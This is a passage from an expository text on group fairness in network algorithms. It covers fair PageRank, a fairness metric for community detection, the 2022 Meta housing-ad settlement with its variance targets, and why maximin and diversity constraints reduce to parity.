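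Fixing a group's total score still allows any distribution of that total among its members. *FairRARI* (2026) addresses this by adding a minimum-score criterion, which a planner can combine with a fixed total for each group. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) changes the weights of existing links and gives limits on what this can achieve. If jumps have probability 0.15 and land uniformly, a group with a fifth of the population will always have between 3 and 88 per cent of the total score.

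### Which communities an algorithm finds

Community detection divides a network into sets of people with dense ties to one another. Fairness here concerns accuracy, since an algorithm that finds large groups correctly can still misrepresent small ones by merging them into the large ones. If a planner then uses the detected communities as the groups for a seeding constraint, a small group that was merged into a larger one has no separate guarantee.

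de Vink and Saxena (2024), in *Group Fairness Metrics for Community Detection Methods in Social Networks*, start from networks whose true communities are known. They match each true community to the detected one that resembles it most and score the match, for example by the fraction of members whom the algorithm placed correctly. Next, they plot the scores against community size, rescaled from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and fit a straight line. If the line rises by Δy from one end to the other, the fairness measure is

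Φ = (2/π) arctan(Δy).

A rise of 0.7 gives Φ = 0.39. Φ is positive when the algorithm finds large communities better and negative when it finds small ones better, and zero counts as fair. Φ is also zero when the algorithm finds every community equally badly, so it should be reported with a measure of quality, and de Vink and Saxena report both.

One study tested 24 methods of detecting communities. On artificial networks of 10,000 people with few ties between communities, all but four methods favoured large communities. A few, including the widely used Infomap and Walktrap, were both accurate and close to fair. When communities were heavily interlinked, no method found small ones well, and the methods that scored as fair did so because they performed poorly on communities of every size. Fairness and accuracy were not correlated across the networks, so a planner cannot assume that the most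 accurate method is the fairest or that fairness must reduce accuracy.

Other researchers define fairness in community detection as balance, meaning that every detected community should have the same mix of, say, men and women as the population. Balance can conflict with accuracy. If a network consists of a circle of women and a circle of men, an algorithm that finds both circles perfectly has the worst possible balance. Balance makes sense if the communities will be used to decide something, such as who works in which team, but much less sense if they are meant to describe the network.

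### Housing adverts on Facebook

The best-known case of a platform having to meet a numerical standard of this kind concerns advertising, where the platform's algorithm chooses which members of the advertiser's selected audience see an advert. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case at the same time. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms decided who saw housing adverts partly by characteristics such as race and sex. Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, to stop using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce the disparities.

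The settlement compares the eligible audience for an advert with the people shown it. If women are half of the eligible users and get 58 per cent of the showings, the difference, which the settlement calls the variance, is 8 percentage points. By the end of 2023, the variance had to be no more than 10 points for 91.7 per cent of the adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81 per cent when measured by estimated race. This is equity applied to showings, with a tolerance in percentage points, so a group with 12 per cent of the eligible audience and 3 per cent of the showings would pass.

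Meta's system measures the mix while an advert is running and adjusts its bids in the auctions for screen space to move the mix towards the target. It estimates race from names and postcodes. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying adverts. It reduced the variance but raised the cost of each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They point out that the settlement permits this kind of levelling down and that it counts showings, so one person who sees an advert five times counts as much as five people who see it once. An alternative they tried reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

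Court oversight under the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court or the parties extended it, the settlement has not required Meta to meet the targets since then. Private plaintiffs can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact.

### Why maximin and diversity are rare here

Maximin mostly turns into parity when the total to be shared is fixed. PageRank scores always add up to 1, so the average score per person in a network of n people is 1/n. The lowest group average cannot exceed 1/n, and it reaches 1/n only when all the groups have the same average, which is parity. The same is true of a fixed number of recommendations shared among groups. The total spread depends on the seeds, so maximin and parity can favor different seeds. In a ranking, maximin would differ from parity only where exact parity is impossible,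 as it can be when a planner changes only the jumps.

The diversity constraint depends on what each group could achieve alone. This is uninformative in a ranking, because any group ranked by itself holds the whole score. If the planner scales that score down by the group's share of the population, as Fain and colleagues do for public projects, each group is entitled to exactly its population share. These shares add up to 1, so no group can have more than its share, and the constraint is the same as statistical parity.

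For recommended links, a stand-alone standard would mean running the recommender on only a group's own members and ties, then requiring the full system to serve the group at least as well. In the network of 25 people, the run on B alone could show each member at most the four others, some of whom are already their friends. The standard would be lowest for the smallest groups. It would also judge how well a group is served by its internal contacts, although the usual complaint is that recommenders show people too few outsiders.

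The idea fits community detection better. An algorithm may separate two circles of friends within a minority when run on the minority alone but merge them when run on the whole network, because some methods miss small communities in large networks. The stand-alone standard would require the algorithm to find a group's circles at least as accurately as it does when run on that group alone. Accuracy, unlike a fixed number of seeds, need not be divided between groups, so a planner might be able to meet every group's minimum.

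Advertising may be the most practical case. A platform could be required to show a housing advert to at least as many members of each group as the advert would reach if the advertiser spent a proportional share of the budget on that group alone. A budget can be divided more finely than a set of seeds, so rounding would matter little, and the platform could not meet this minimum by showing the advert to fewer people. But, as with seeds, a group that is harder to reach would have a lower minimum.
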